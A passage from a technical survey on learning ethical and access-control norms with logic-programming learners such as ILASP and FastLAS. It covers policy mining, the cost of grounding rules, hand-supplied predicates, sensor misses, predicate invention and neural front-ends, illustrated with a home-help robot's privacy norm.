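One rule lets planners set schedules, which is sensible and general. Another grants every request by one particular user, and a similar rule grants every request that concerns department 4.

FastLAS memorised such details because it had to satisfy every example. If no general rule explained a grant, it had to add a rule for that case alone. D'Asaro then gave each example a penalty of 1. Leaving an outlier uncovered now added 1 to the total penalty, while even the shortest rule with a condition added 2. With this change, FastLAS returned about nine rules, recall rose from 0.905 to 1, and F1 rose to 0.974.

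The new policy is much easier to read. Under it, accountants may set costs and managers may handle budgets. But it also lets anyone read anything, and it grants any request by an employee. At the ratio used in the table above, its precision of 0.950 means it grants about 53 of every 98 forbidden requests. All the examples had the same penalty, so the grants, which outnumber the refusals ten to one, dominate the score. A higher penalty for the refused requests would push FastLAS towards a stricter policy.

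The vocabulary is also partly responsible. Xu and Stoller's rule about tasks requires that the person and the task belong to the same project. To express that, a rule needs a variable that stands for the project in both places. With only fixed values, the learner would need a separate rule for every project, and those rules would not cover new projects. A learner can therefore reach an F1 of 0.974 while missing one of the policy's main ideas.

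### Policy mining with language models

More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, asked language models to find the rules directly. The researchers used 20 known rules to generate tables of people and resources, with about 10 per cent of the entries marked as granted. Google's Gemini Pro, prompted to reason step by step, had an F1 of 1.00 on a table with 1,000 entries, 0.36 with 4,000 and 0.68 with 5,000. The smaller Gemini Flash scored 0.90 with 4,000 entries and 0.24 with 5,000. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but the erratic results are still a reason to check a model's rules against the log, which a computer can do quickly.

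*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The model writes a program that reads an organisation's log files, a conventional algorithm finds the rules, and a model then explains them in plain language so that managers can correct them. The correction matters because logs also reflect old settings and manual changes that nobody documented, so the learned rules describe what the organisation has been doing, which may not be what anyone intended.

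Other recent work deals with missing data. In *LLM-Based Fine-Grained ABAC Policy Generation*, Mai, Ghate and colleagues (2025) combine several language models to generate policies when training examples are scarce. More and Sural report that this method needed a final step that adjusts rule priorities using known correct decisions. *An Approach for Handling Missing Attribute Values in Attribute-Based Access Control Policy Mining* (2025) concerns logs in which some attributes are unknown.

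Replacing logs with written policies is risky. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) took explicit restrictions of the form "only these people may do this" from the descriptions of five public policies. One of the researchers and three language models independently turned these restrictions into denial rules. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the denial rules blocked something the policy permits. In 97 per cent of these conflicts, the permission came from a different policy rule from the one the restriction described.

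One section of a policy may say that only accountants can change a budget figure, while another gives the same right to project leaders. Without a check, the four sets of rules would have blocked between 16 and 78 per cent of what the policies grant. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati could find these errors because they had the complete policies and could test every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy. A household's norms can't be tested this way because nobody has a complete list of them.

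### How everyday norms differ

Access control involves far more people, resources and requests than any care-home study, and new requests arrive all the time. However, it has fewer interacting norms than a realistic normative domain. The true Project Management policy has about ten rules, and each grants access independently of the others.

Much of the progress also depends on the organisation's records. A personnel database already records who is an accountant, and a file system records what type of document someone wants to open. Cotrini notes that access-control data usually have fewer than 20 attributes, which matters because Rhapsody's running time can grow exponentially with their number. The home-help robot has no database recording whether somebody has invited it in or whether the smoke in the kitchen is an emergency.

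Relations are harder to leave out of household norms than out of access-control policies. An access-control policy without "same project" can still score well because roles and actions predict most of the answers. The guardianship norm no longer serves its purpose if the rule can't connect a particular child with that child's guardian, which takes three variables.

The labels also differ. An access-control system decides each request separately, so every logged case has one person, one action and a clear yes or no. Residents may comment on an evening as a whole, or say nothing because they were asleep, out or too polite to complain. The two settings also differ in which errors go unreported. An employee who can't open a file will report it, while wrongful access tends to pass unnoticed. At home, people are likely to complain when the robot intrudes, but may never notice that it has stopped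 entering rooms where it would have been welcome.

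## The cost of replacing variables with objects

An access request involves one person, one resource and one action, so there are few ways to apply a policy rule to it. The guardianship norm has variables for a room, a child and a guardian. Before a solver can apply the norm, a program called a grounder has to replace these variables with actual objects, and the number of ways to do that can reach billions.

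### From one rule to 8 billion

An instance of a rule is a copy with objects in place of its variables. With n objects, there are n choices for each variable, so a rule with v variables has up to n^v instances. Doubling the number of objects multiplies that limit by 2^v. Beiser, Woltran and Hecher (2025) explain in *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* that the limit for a whole program is roughly the program's size times n^v, where v is the number of variables in the rule that has the most.

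Suppose the home-help robot now works in a larger home with 200 objects: 8 rooms, 12 people (counting visitors), 20 cupboards and 160 smaller things. It keeps a record of 1,000 moments, so the guardianship norm needs a variable for time:

```
violation(T) :- enters(R,T), in(P,R,T), child(P), guardian(Q,P),
                not consents(Q,T), not emergency(T).
```

If any object can replace `R`, `P` and `Q`, this one norm has 200 × 200 × 200 × 1,000 = 8 billion instances. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 800 gigabytes.

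Most of these instances are absurd, such as those in which a cupboard is the guardian of a spoon. If the designer declares that `R` is a room and that `P` and `Q` are people, 8 × 12 × 12 × 1,000 = 1,152,000 instances remain.

Modern grounders remove many more. *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming* (Kaminski and Schaub, 2021) describes how gringo, the grounder inside Clingo, does this. Gringo keeps a list of atoms that might be true, starting with the facts. It writes out an instance only if every condition without `not` is on the list, then adds the instance's head to the list. If the robot entered a room at 40 of the 1,000 moments and the home has six child-guardian pairs, the norm has at most 40 × 6 = 240 instances.

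Even these disappear before the solver starts. No predicate in the robot's program depends on its own negation, and gringo can evaluate such programs completely, so its output is only a list of facts, including the violations. Kaminski and Schaub prove that these simplifications don't change the answer sets. In one of their examples, gringo reduces a two-line program with infinitely many instances to a single fact.

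### When little can be left out

The grounder could discard so much because the record already gave everyone's location. A robot that plans ahead has no such record, so the solver has to choose where the robot will go, and `enters(R,T)` might be true for any room at any moment. The guardianship norm is still manageable because the six pairs are known, which limits it to 8 × 1,000 × 6 = 48,000 instances.

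Other norms are worse. Suppose Anna and another resident own 80 of the smaller things each, and neither wants to find the other's belongings in the same cupboard:

```
:- stored(A,C,T), stored(B,C,T), different_owners(A,B).
```

If the robot is planning where to put everything, any item might be in any cupboard at any moment. With 80 × 80 pairs of items with different owners, 20 cupboards and 1,000 moments, there are 128 million instances. This count already excludes instances ruled out by types and ownership.

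Beiser and colleagues give a similar example with a rule about three points that are all connected to each other. If 100 points lie along a single path, the rule has no instances. If every point might be connected to every other, it has about a million. Both cases have the same number of objects, so that number alone is a poor predictor of the ground program's size.

### Grounding inside the learner

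A learner has more to ground than an agent that applies finished norms, because it must also ground the candidate rules. ILASP1 and ILASP2 turn a learning task into an answer set program that works out what the chosen rules derive in every example, so the program in effect needs a copy of the candidates for each example. The number of ground rules is therefore proportional to the number of examples, as Law and colleagues explain.

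Fourteen of the robot's original 16 candidates contain the variable `R`, so each has three instances in a flat with three rooms. The other two have one instance each. That makes 44 instances per case, 220 for the five cases, and 22,000 if the residents judge 500 cases.

For the guardianship norm, the smallest rule space considered earlier had 31,180 rules. In the larger home, each rule has up to 8 × 12 × 12 = 1,152 instances at a single moment. The whole rule space therefore has up to about 36 million instances per case, or 18 billion for 500 cases.

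The facts in the cases rule out many of these, but not those that combine facts from different cases. ILASP2 puts the facts of all the cases into one program and marks each fact with its case. If the robot enters the kitchen in one case and Anna is in the kitchen in another, the grounder has to allow for both at once, although no case contains both.

ILASP2i reduces the number of examples the learner must ground. Many examples are redundant because any hypothesis that covers one also covers the others. Suppose the 500 judgments are the robot's five cases, repeated 100 times each. ILASP2i lists only examples that its current hypothesis fails to cover, and that hypothesis covers everything already on the list, so it never adds a second copy of a case. The list has at most five examples, and the learner grounds at most 220 instances instead of 22,000. ILASP2i still checks all 500 cases, but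 each check takes little computation because it involves only the current hypothesis.

Law, Russo and Broda (2016), in *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples*, compared the two versions on several tasks. The closest to norm learning concern an agent that has to learn which moves it may make on a grid:

| What the agent learns | Examples | ILASP2 | ILASP2i |
|---|---|---|---|
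| Which moves are valid | 200 | 445 s, 4.7 GB | 39 s, 0.1 GB |
| The same, with a concept it has to invent | 50 | No result after 6 hours | 9 s, 0.2 GB |
| Valid moves, and never to visit a cell twice | 200 | 809 s, 2.9 GB | 60 s, 0.1 GB |
| Why some routes are better than others | 400 routes, 390 comparisons | Ran out of memory | 408 s, 0.8 GB |

The gain was larger in a task about people's preferences between journeys. With 200 examples, ILASP2i was over 100 times as fast as ILASP2 and used less than a hundredth of the memory. ILASP2 ran out of memory with more than 200 examples.

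Part of the gain comes from contexts. The length of a journey leg could be any whole number from 1 to 20,000, and background knowledge for every possible journey would have to include them all. A context contains only the distances in one observed journey, and ILASP2i loads only the contexts of the examples on its list. When Law and colleagues moved all the contexts into the background knowledge in advance, the second task in the table took 212 seconds instead of 9.

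If no two examples overlap, ILASP2i eventually adds all of them to its list and is slower than ILASP2. FastLAS instead reduces the number of candidate rules.

### Ways to ground less

The cheapest remedy is to split a rule in two. In the guardianship norm, the guardian matters only because they haven't consented, so a helper predicate can deal with that first:

```
unconsented(P,T) :- guardian(Q,P), moment(T), not consents(Q,T).
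violation(T) :- enters(R,T), in(P,R,T), child(P),
                unconsented(P,T), not emergency(T).
```

Each rule now relates two objects and a moment. Without types, that makes 2 × 200 × 200 × 1,000 = 80 million instances instead of 8 billion, and the verdicts stay the same. Beiser and colleagues describe a tool, Lpopt, that finds such splits automatically. It can't split the cupboard norm, because every pair of its four variables appears together in some condition.

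Body-decoupled grounding helps there by grounding each condition separately instead of writing out every combination. For the cupboard norm, each `stored` condition has 160 × 20 × 1,000 = 3.2 million instances, so the total is about 6.4 million rather than 128 million. But the solver then has to check whether any combination of these breaks the norm, which can take longer than the full grounding would have. For a rule that derives something, such as `violation(T)`, the method also has to check that each conclusion is justified, and this can cancel the benefit.

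Hybrid grounding uses this method for some rules and ordinary grounding for the rest. Originally, a person had to choose the method for each rule. The 2025 system by Beiser and colleagues, newground3, automates this choice using each rule's structure and its estimated size under both methods. They tested it on 1,000 problems that are hard to ground, with limits of 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes. The standard grounders gringo and idlv allowed 218 and 281 of the problems to be solved on their own, and 566 and 710 when combined with newground3.

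Those problems suit the method well because they came from earlier work on it and used random, often dense graphs. But on 8,509 problems from a solver competition, newground3 did only slightly worse than gringo or idlv alone, solving about 30 fewer than the roughly 5,450 that each of them solved.

Lazy grounding starts solving at once and writes out an instance of a rule only when the search reaches a point where the rule could apply. This saves memory, but the solver has less of the problem available at any time and can search in the wrong place for longer. Alpha, a lazy-grounding system, solved 183 of the 1,640 competition problems it could run, while gringo with an ordinary solver solved 1,255.

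Compilation turns selected rules into small programs inside the solver, which check the rules during the search, so these rules don't need to be grounded. ProASP, which works this way, solved 389 of the 500 hard-to-ground problems that it could run, while gringo solved 149 of them and newground3 at most 288. However, ProASP accepts only part of the language and could run only 320 of the 8,509 competition problems.

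A system can avoid grounding numbers by passing arithmetic to a separate solver, as *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (Dhakal and Lierler, 2026) describes. In the paper's main example, a salesman's route, the grounder handles the cities and roads, and the other solver adds up the travel times. If a norm required the robot to return a borrowed thing within ten minutes, the solver could likewise treat the return time as an unknown number rather than one of 1,000 moments, though the people and things would still need grounding.

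### Leaving objects out

In *Diminution*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take the simpler approach of grounding the program with only some of its objects. They call a selection of objects admissible if every answer set of the smaller program can be extended to an answer set of the full one. An admissible selection is safe if every answer set of the full program contains an answer set of the smaller one.

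For example, a map might have to be coloured with only three colours so that neighbouring places differ. If the selection omits one place, the solver may use all three colours on its neighbours, leaving none for that place when it is added back. Checking whether a selection is admissible is coNP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and in practice people rely on heuristics.

One of their tests used VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. A language model drafted a rough plan, and the system kept only the objects connected with that plan. With Clingo, average grounding time fell from 144 to 14 seconds, and the share of tasks that timed out fell from 62 to 5 per cent. The true difference in grounding time is probably larger, because the averages include tasks that timed out partway. But Yang and colleagues chose the tasks so that at least one solution remained after the reduction,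 which a robot in a real home can't count on.

Norms make this riskier. Suppose the draft plan for fetching a cup mentions the cup and the bedroom, but not the child asleep there. The smaller program then has no instance of the guardianship norm for that child, so entering looks permitted. If the norm is a strict constraint, this selection of objects isn't admissible, because the full program would reject the plan. Only a check of the finished plan against all the norms and objects would reveal the error. That check takes little computation, since a finished plan is as definite as a record of past events.

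### Placing 30,000 parts

*Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (Semmelrock and Friedrich, 2026) tested most of these remedies on one industrial task, a puzzle about houses that Siemens created as a simplified version of designing electronic systems. The solver has to put things into cabinets and cabinets into rooms, with at most five things per cabinet and four cabinets per room. Each cabinet and each room may hold only one person's things. Each test allowed one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory.

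Most of the trouble probably comes from one constraint, which keeps things and cabinets in numerical order by comparing two of each. With 400 things and 80 cabinets, that constraint alone has about 252 million combinations of two things and two cabinets. With 30,000 things and 6,000 cabinets, it has about 8 quadrillion.

| Method | Tool | Most things placed, all at once | Most things placed, in batches |
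|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grounding | Clingo | 400 | 2,850 |
| Lazy grounding with expert hints | Alpha | about 2,100 | not tested |
| Compilation | ProASP | 350 | 5,900 |
| Hybrid grounding | newground, an earlier version | 50 | 400 |
| Constraint-aware guessing | Clingo | not tested | 6,200 |

Real systems may have 30,000 modules, and their constraints are more complicated. Semmelrock and Friedrich estimate by extrapolation that placing that many modules at once with ordinary grounding would take more than 5 exabytes (5 million terabytes) and more than 10,000 years.

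Working in batches gave the largest improvement. The solver places a few people's things, fixes those placements, and moves on to the next few people. This works only if the solver never has to undo an earlier placement. The puzzle chosen for the study meets this condition because each person's things can be placed independently.

Constraint-aware guessing adds conditions that stop the grounder from writing out placements that are already impossible, such as putting another thing in a full cabinet. With 2,100 things, this reduced the size of the last batch's ground program by 99.6 per cent. Grounding still took about 94 per cent of the running time, and solving took 1.5 per cent.

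A home contains far fewer than 30,000 relevant objects, so these limits are less of a concern for household robots than for Siemens. However, the puzzle has no time steps, and planning household tasks in VirtualHome often timed out when all the objects were included, even though the plans averaged only 12 steps.

### Grounding in published norm learning

None of the norm-learning experiments described so far was large enough to test this limit. The insulin study had seven people and ten time points, so a rule about two people at one moment had at most 490 instances. MedEthEx compares scores and has no objects to substitute for variables. XHAIL's reported times for the customer-service answers don't separate grounding from search.

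The closest thing to direct evidence that grounding limits norm learning is the agent on the grid, where ILASP2 failed on two of the four tasks. However, ILASP2i solved all four, and the tasks concern permitted moves rather than ethics. Grounding is a well-documented obstacle in planning and configuration. It is expected to be one for norm learning too, but this has not yet been documented for norms learned from people's judgments. Grounding will matter most if the norms relate several people and things over time and the learner has many cases that don't overlap.

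A robot that only checks its next action can use a much smaller ground program. At a single moment, the guardianship norm has at most 1,152 instances in the larger home, or at most 144 if the robot considers only the room it is about to enter. It can repeat this check 1,000 times, discarding the ground program after each check, so the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the record.

However, the "current surroundings" must include more than what the robot can see. The child's guardian may be at work, and leaving that person out would remove the instance of the norm that forbids the robot to enter. Checking one step at a time can also lead the robot into a position where every next action breaks some norm, which planning ahead could have avoided.

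Some norms also depend on past events. If Anna told the robot an hour ago to stay out of the bedroom until morning, nothing in the current scene shows it. The robot can store a fact such as `asked_to_stay_out(bedroom)` instead of a full record of what happened, but only if someone decided beforehand that such requests are worth remembering.

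## Predicates that people must supply by hand

Before a learner can use `asked_to_stay_out(bedroom)`, somebody has to think of that predicate and arrange for the robot to record it. People must also do other work before learning starts: choose the rest of the vocabulary, decide which predicates hold in each case, write background definitions, and set the language bias. They also judge the cases, but a resident can do that without knowing any logic.

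### Four jobs before learning starts

In their care-robot study, Dyoub and colleagues list everything the learner received for the rule about taking another resident's insulin:

| Job | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | `hasInsuline`, `notdiabetic` and `unethical` |
| Facts of each case | Six observations, for instance that person 1 has insulin and is not diabetic at time 5 |
| Background definitions | Seven people, ten time points and one action |
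| Language bias | `unethical` as the head, and `notdiabetic` as a condition, with or without `not` |

Every observation records that the person has insulin, but the language bias doesn't allow `hasInsuline` as a condition, which leaves one predicate to build a rule from. In the accompanying story, the robot asks its teacher what to do, and the teacher asks whether the other resident is diabetic, so a person had already found the feature that matters.

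For the customer-service chatbot, the trainer enters a request, a reply and a verdict on the reply. One reply tells the customer that they will become fat without the product, and the facts recorded for it are that it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. Translating the sentence into logical notation is fairly mechanical, but adding those two facts takes judgment. Dyoub and colleagues also added to the background knowledge, by hand, a norm that giving customers incorrect information is unethical.

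The Andersons' systems need numbers instead of yes-or-no facts. In MedEthEx, users answer questions through an interface, and the system converts their answers into duty values. Anderson and colleagues say that getting the data for ethical judgments is a problem for AI in general. They give this as one reason to start with an adviser, which can prompt people for the data it needs.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how an eldercare robot gets its values. The robot reduces each situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the patient has refused medication. The project's ethicist supplied duty values for a number of example situations, and a program turned these into a decision tree. For any combination of perceptions, the tree gives 42 values, one for each of six actions on each of seven duties.

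Suppose the robot has reminded a patient to take medicine and the patient has refused. Warning the patient that the robot will notify an overseer scores −1 on respect for autonomy, and notifying the overseer straight away scores −2. The two actions have the same values on the other six duties. The learned principle therefore ranks the warning higher, but the actions would have tied if the ethicist's examples had not led to a lower value for notifying.

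For the CAVIAR videos, Law and colleagues used people's positions, which a machine had extracted from the video, and human annotators' labels of who was interacting. People also had to choose the activities and set the language bias. ILASP3's lower F1 score on these data suggests that a restrictive language bias can hurt performance even when the facts are good.

### Distinctions that the vocabulary lacks

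Suppose the residents are happy for the robot to enter when invited, unless somebody in the room is undressed. The vocabulary has no predicate for being undressed. Over several months, the robot enters an occupied bedroom after an invitation 100 times. The residents count 80 of these entries as acceptable and 20 as violations, but the recorded facts are the same every time. Any rule based on those facts gives the same verdict in all 100 cases, so it gets at least 20 wrong.

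The same count works for any set of cases. Put cases with identical facts into the same group, and let v be the number of violations in a group and n the number of acceptable cases. The learned rules must then make at least

Σ min(v, n)

mistakes, where the sum runs over the groups. With 10,000 entries in the same proportions, the minimum is 2,000 mistakes. More cases only give a better estimate of the error rate. (If rules may mention particular dates, a learner can separate the cases by memorising them, but such rules are useless the next day.)

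GenEth uses such conflicts to find missing features and scales that are too coarse. In the driving example, the scale for harm to people originally ran from −1 to +1. Anderson and Anderson extended it to run from −2 to +2 because a case involving a bale of hay and a car close behind needed a stronger value.

This only works if someone has judged two cases that look identical and both judgments are correct. In a home, the 20 violations might come from one resident who dislikes the robot. The learner can't distinguish such a disagreement from a missing predicate. If the cases have penalties, FastLAS may leave the 20 violations uncovered.

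The chatbot's vocabulary seems to have a gap of this kind. Dyoub and colleagues consider it acceptable to appeal to customers' emotions but unethical to manipulate customers by provoking fear or sadness. But the vocabulary has only one predicate for both, `exploitEmotions`. In the fourth case, a reply exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer marks it as acceptable. The learned rules then forbid only replies that lack evidence or spread a false belief. They allow the chatbot to frighten a customer into buying something, as long as what it says is true and supported by evidence.

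### Predicates that already contain the judgment

Some predicates are easy to apply once somebody has thought of them. Others, such as `misleading(Reply)` or `vulnerable(Person)`, are open-textured, meaning that nobody can settle in advance everything they apply to. If a norm forbids a robot to discuss money with vulnerable residents, most of the moral difficulty lies in deciding who is vulnerable. A learner that receives `vulnerable(anna)` as a fact doesn't have to make that decision.

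In MedEthEx, the right action can depend on one such term, "fully autonomous". A decision counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, irrational fears or values that will probably change. In one of Anderson and colleagues' training cases, a patient who has resigned himself to being an outcast refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face. The doctor believes that depression caused the refusal, so accepting it scores only +1 on autonomy, and the right action is to try again to change his mind.

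Another doctor might see the same resignation as a settled attitude to life. Accepting the refusal would then score +2 on autonomy, which would raise its advantage on that duty from 2 to 3 and trigger the learned clause for fully autonomous decisions. The system would now recommend accepting the refusal, although neither the learned rules nor the facts about the surgery have changed. This clause decides nine of the 18 possible cases, so in those cases whoever assesses the patient's autonomy in effect makes the decision.

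Dyoub and colleagues argue that rules have to be learned from cases partly because codes of conduct contain open-textured terms. That is a good reason to use cases, but the learned rules can contain such terms too. The chatbot's rules replace the general duty of honesty with a ban on spreading false beliefs, and somebody still has to decide whether an exaggerated slogan spreads one. A designer could have the learner define `misleading` using simpler predicates, such as whether a reply leaves out a known side effect, but someone would then have to decide which side effects are worth mentioning.

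The learned rules are still of some use. Two ethicists who agree on every duty value may disagree about which duty should take priority, and MedEthEx learns an answer to that question.

### Missed detections

Even a well-chosen predicate can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose Anna is in bed under a thick blanket and the robot's sensor doesn't detect her. The program can't derive `occupied(bedroom)`, so it treats the room as empty, and the norm doesn't forbid the robot to enter.

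The kind of error depends on where the missing fact appears in the rule. If the robot misses a condition without `not`, such as `occupied(R)`, it may do something forbidden. If it misses an exception, such as `emergency`, the prohibition still applies, and the robot stays outside even when the room is filling with smoke.

The care robot's two rules differ in the same way. The insulin rule makes Hal refuse when there is no information about the other resident. The COVID-19 rule applies only if the program can derive `positiveCovid`, so Hal may take an untested resident to the bar. The rules differ because the insulin rule's predicate names the safe state, while `positiveCovid` names the dangerous one. A designer who names predicates without thinking about missing data may choose the wrong default.

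For the home-help robot, the designer could replace `occupied(R)` with `not seen_empty(R)`, where `seen_empty(R)` is true only after the robot has scanned the whole room and found nobody. An unscanned room would then count as possibly occupied. This protects privacy better, but the robot would have to stay out of every room it can't see into, and a scan could still overlook Anna under the blanket.

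Missed detections also affect learning. Suppose the sensor missed Anna in case 1 of the robot's five original cases, so that the only recorded fact is `enters(bedroom)` but the verdict is still "violation". To derive that verdict, a rule must leave out `occupied(R)`, but every such rule also derives a violation in case 2 or case 3, where there was none. None of the 16 candidates fits, so FastLAS finds no solution. If case 1 has a penalty instead of being binding, the best hypothesis is the empty one, however large the penalty is. Because case 1 was the only violation, one missed detection removes the whole norm.

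The eldercare robot also treats every perception that isn't true as false. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions are often unreliable, and they add a way to handle contradictions, such as when the robot perceives its battery as both low and fully charged. Under their rules, these can't both be true, and "fully charged" overrides "low" only if the battery is working normally. The robot is also given the fact that it isn't, so it concludes that the battery is low. This helps when two readings conflict, but if the robot fails to notice that a patient has been lying still for hours, there may be no other reading that conflicts with the error.

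### Predicates that the learner invents

Researchers have long tried to reduce the need for a complete vocabulary through predicate invention, in which the learner defines new predicates from those it already has. Cropper and Dumančić use the standard example of learning what a grandparent is from `mother` and `father`. Without a new predicate, this takes four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. A learner that invents `inv` needs only three, and the predicate turns out to mean "parent":

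```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Here invention saves one rule. For the guardianship norm, it makes possible a rule that the original vocabulary can't express, under which one guardian's consent is enough. The learner would need something like this:

```
violation :- enters(R), in(P,R), child(P),
             not inv1(P), not emergency.
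inv1(P) :- guardian(Q,P), consents(Q).
```

Suppose a child called Ben is in the bedroom and has two parents, Maria and Tom. If only Maria consents, her consent makes `inv1(ben)` true, and the robot may enter. If neither consents, `inv1(ben)` isn't true, and entering is a violation. The earlier rule gives a violation in both cases, because Tom hasn't consented in either. The new rules also work for a child with one guardian or five.

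*Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* describes NOPI, a system designed to find rules of this form without the user specifying which predicate to invent. Most ILP systems can't invent predicates. ILASP can if the user specifies the new symbols beforehand, but the original FastLAS can't.

Inventing predicates is hard because the learner isn't told which predicates it needs. In a later survey, also called *Inductive Logic Programming at 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) point out that it is unclear how many arguments a new predicate should have, or in what order. If the object types are people and rooms, a predicate with one or two arguments can take six forms, each with many possible definitions. Still, in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) found that invention made their system learn much better when a new predicate was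 useful and added little time when it wasn't.

*Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) gives an example in which influence spreads through a network in two steps. When the learner could not invent a predicate for two-step connections, it failed on all but the simplest task. An ordinary rule with three variables can describe two steps, so the obstacle was probably this learner's language bias. Even with the new predicate, accuracy stayed poor until a separate solver found the right numerical threshold. A norm about how long a resident may lie still before the robot calls for help would also need such a threshold.

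Language models have recently made predicate invention more practical. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine types of poker hand. It disguised the cards as railway cars so that the models couldn't rely on knowing poker, and gave them only three predicates, for a car, its shape and its load. A language model looks at a few examples and proposes new predicates. The logic language Prolog runs these on further examples and returns the results so that the model can revise them. An ordinary ILP system then learns the rule.

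| Method | Correct rules learned |
|---|---|
| ILP alone, with each card in a fixed position | 6 of 9 |
| ILP alone, without fixed positions | 0 of 9 |
| Predicates from a language model, unchecked | 58% |
| The same, with the model criticising its own proposals | 73% |
| The same, with checks in Prolog instead | 80% |

The percentages are averages over seven language models. All three methods that use a language model could also reuse predicates from earlier tasks. Without this reuse, success with Prolog checks fell from 80 to 67 per cent. The poker tasks have no noisy judgments or moral terms, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes using language models to invent predicates as a research programme.

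Invented predicates often have names such as `inv1`, which make it harder for residents to check a norm. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to choose better names. A name like `has_consenting_guardian` would help, but a plausible name for a wrong definition could make the mistake harder to notice.

Predicate invention has a limit that better search can't remove. Every invented predicate is ultimately defined from predicates the learner was given, so it has the same truth value in any two situations with the same recorded facts. The suits and ranks of the five cards determine a poker hand, so the learner has all the information it needs. But no combination of `enters`, `occupied` and `invited` determines whether somebody is undressed. If the robot also recorded the time and whether the door was closed, a learner could invent an approximate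 substitute, such as a closed door late in the evening. That would be right more often than chance, but wrong about a resident who closes the door to read.

### Is hand work the main limit?

Faster learners won't help much if the work of supplying predicates by hand, rather than computing time, limits norm learners to small domains. There is some evidence that it does. Anderson and colleagues chose biomedical ethics partly because health workers would probably have the information needed to assess each duty, and because its four duties were easier to manage than Ross's seven. The supply of predicates therefore influenced what they attempted.

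But a research group could manage the work needed for a larger experiment. Suppose people describe 500 cases with 30 predicates each. That takes 15,000 decisions, or about 21 hours at five seconds each, and less if they record only the predicates that are true. Open-textured predicates would take longer, but the work would still be feasible. The effort of describing cases can't by itself explain why so many studies stopped at six.

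Deciding by hand which predicates hold is a much greater obstacle once the robot is in use. If the robot checks 30 predicates at 1,000 moments a day, it needs 30,000 decisions, and nobody will make them by hand. Unless the robot can describe situations in the same way as the carefully described cases a norm was learned from, it can't use that norm.

Access control seems to support the claim that supplying predicates by hand limits scale, because its learners handled far more cases once databases supplied the attributes. However, the logs also supplied the verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Getting predicates from databases also didn't produce a domain with dozens of interacting norms.

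Computing time and manual work also affect each other. Each new predicate enlarges the rule space, so designers have a reason to keep the vocabulary small. On the CAVIAR data, FastLAS ran without the restrictions that Law and colleagues had added by hand for ILASP, so better algorithms can save people some work on the language bias, though not on describing the cases. The strong claim goes too far for ILASP and XHAIL, whose computing limits are well documented, but it is more convincing for a robot that has to apply its norms on its own.

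Learners that don't use logic also depend on how a situation is described. A neural network that learns from camera images can't take account of an invitation that only a microphone could have picked up. One that learns from written reports depends on what the writer chose to mention. But raw images preserve many details that nobody has named, such as whether Anna is dressed, whereas a rule learner loses every detail that has no predicate.

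Existing equipment already provides some of the predicates. Of the eldercare robot's ten perceptions, six could probably come from its battery gauge, the medication schedule and a record of its own actions. The other four are whether the patient is refusing medication, ignoring a warning, not interacting or lying still for too long. Similarly, the home-help robot's navigation system can supply `enters(R)`, and a smoke alarm can supply part of `emergency`. But if Anna calls "come in" while a guest and the robot are both at the door, no ordinary sensor can determine whom she meant.

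## Neural networks and language models as sources of predicates

A neural network that receives both the camera image and the sound might usually identify whom Anna meant by "come in". Such a network can serve as a neural front-end, turning raw input into facts for a rule learner. Researchers have built these front-ends in three ways. At first they trained the network separately and let the rule learner allow for its mistakes. Later they trained the network and learned the rules together, using only the final verdicts. More recent systems use pretrained vision and language models, some of which also supply the vocabulary or draft the rules. Most of the experiments use digits, playing cards and puzzles, and none of the systems described here learned norms from people's judgments.

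### How small errors add up

Suppose a network supplies the eldercare robot's ten yes-or-no perceptions, gets each right 95 per cent of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

| Accuracy per predicate | All 10 right | All 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Even with 99 per cent accuracy on each predicate, a robot that checks ten of them 1,000 times a day would work from a faulty description about 96 times a day.

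These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Mistakes often occur together, for instance when a room is dark, so more descriptions are free of mistakes than the figures suggest. Many mistakes also make no difference. If the home-help robot stays in the corridor, a mistake about whether somebody invited it into the bedroom doesn't matter.

### Treating a network's output as doubtful evidence

ILASP and FastLAS can leave an example uncovered if they pay its penalty. Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2021), in *NSL*, used this to handle a network's mistakes by making the penalty depend on the network's confidence. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, extended the method and explain it with a card game. Each of four players plays a card, and the highest card of the suit that player 1 played wins. The system has to learn this rule from pictures of the cards and the number of the winner:

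1. A trained network looks at each picture and gives a probability for each of the 52 cards.
2. The system keeps the most probable card and writes it as a fact, such as `card(1,10,hearts)`.
3. It takes the lowest of the four confidence scores, multiplies it by 100, rounds down and adds 1. With scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty is 81.
4. The facts become the context of an example that includes the actual winner and excludes the other three players.
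5. ILASP learns the rules from these weighted examples.

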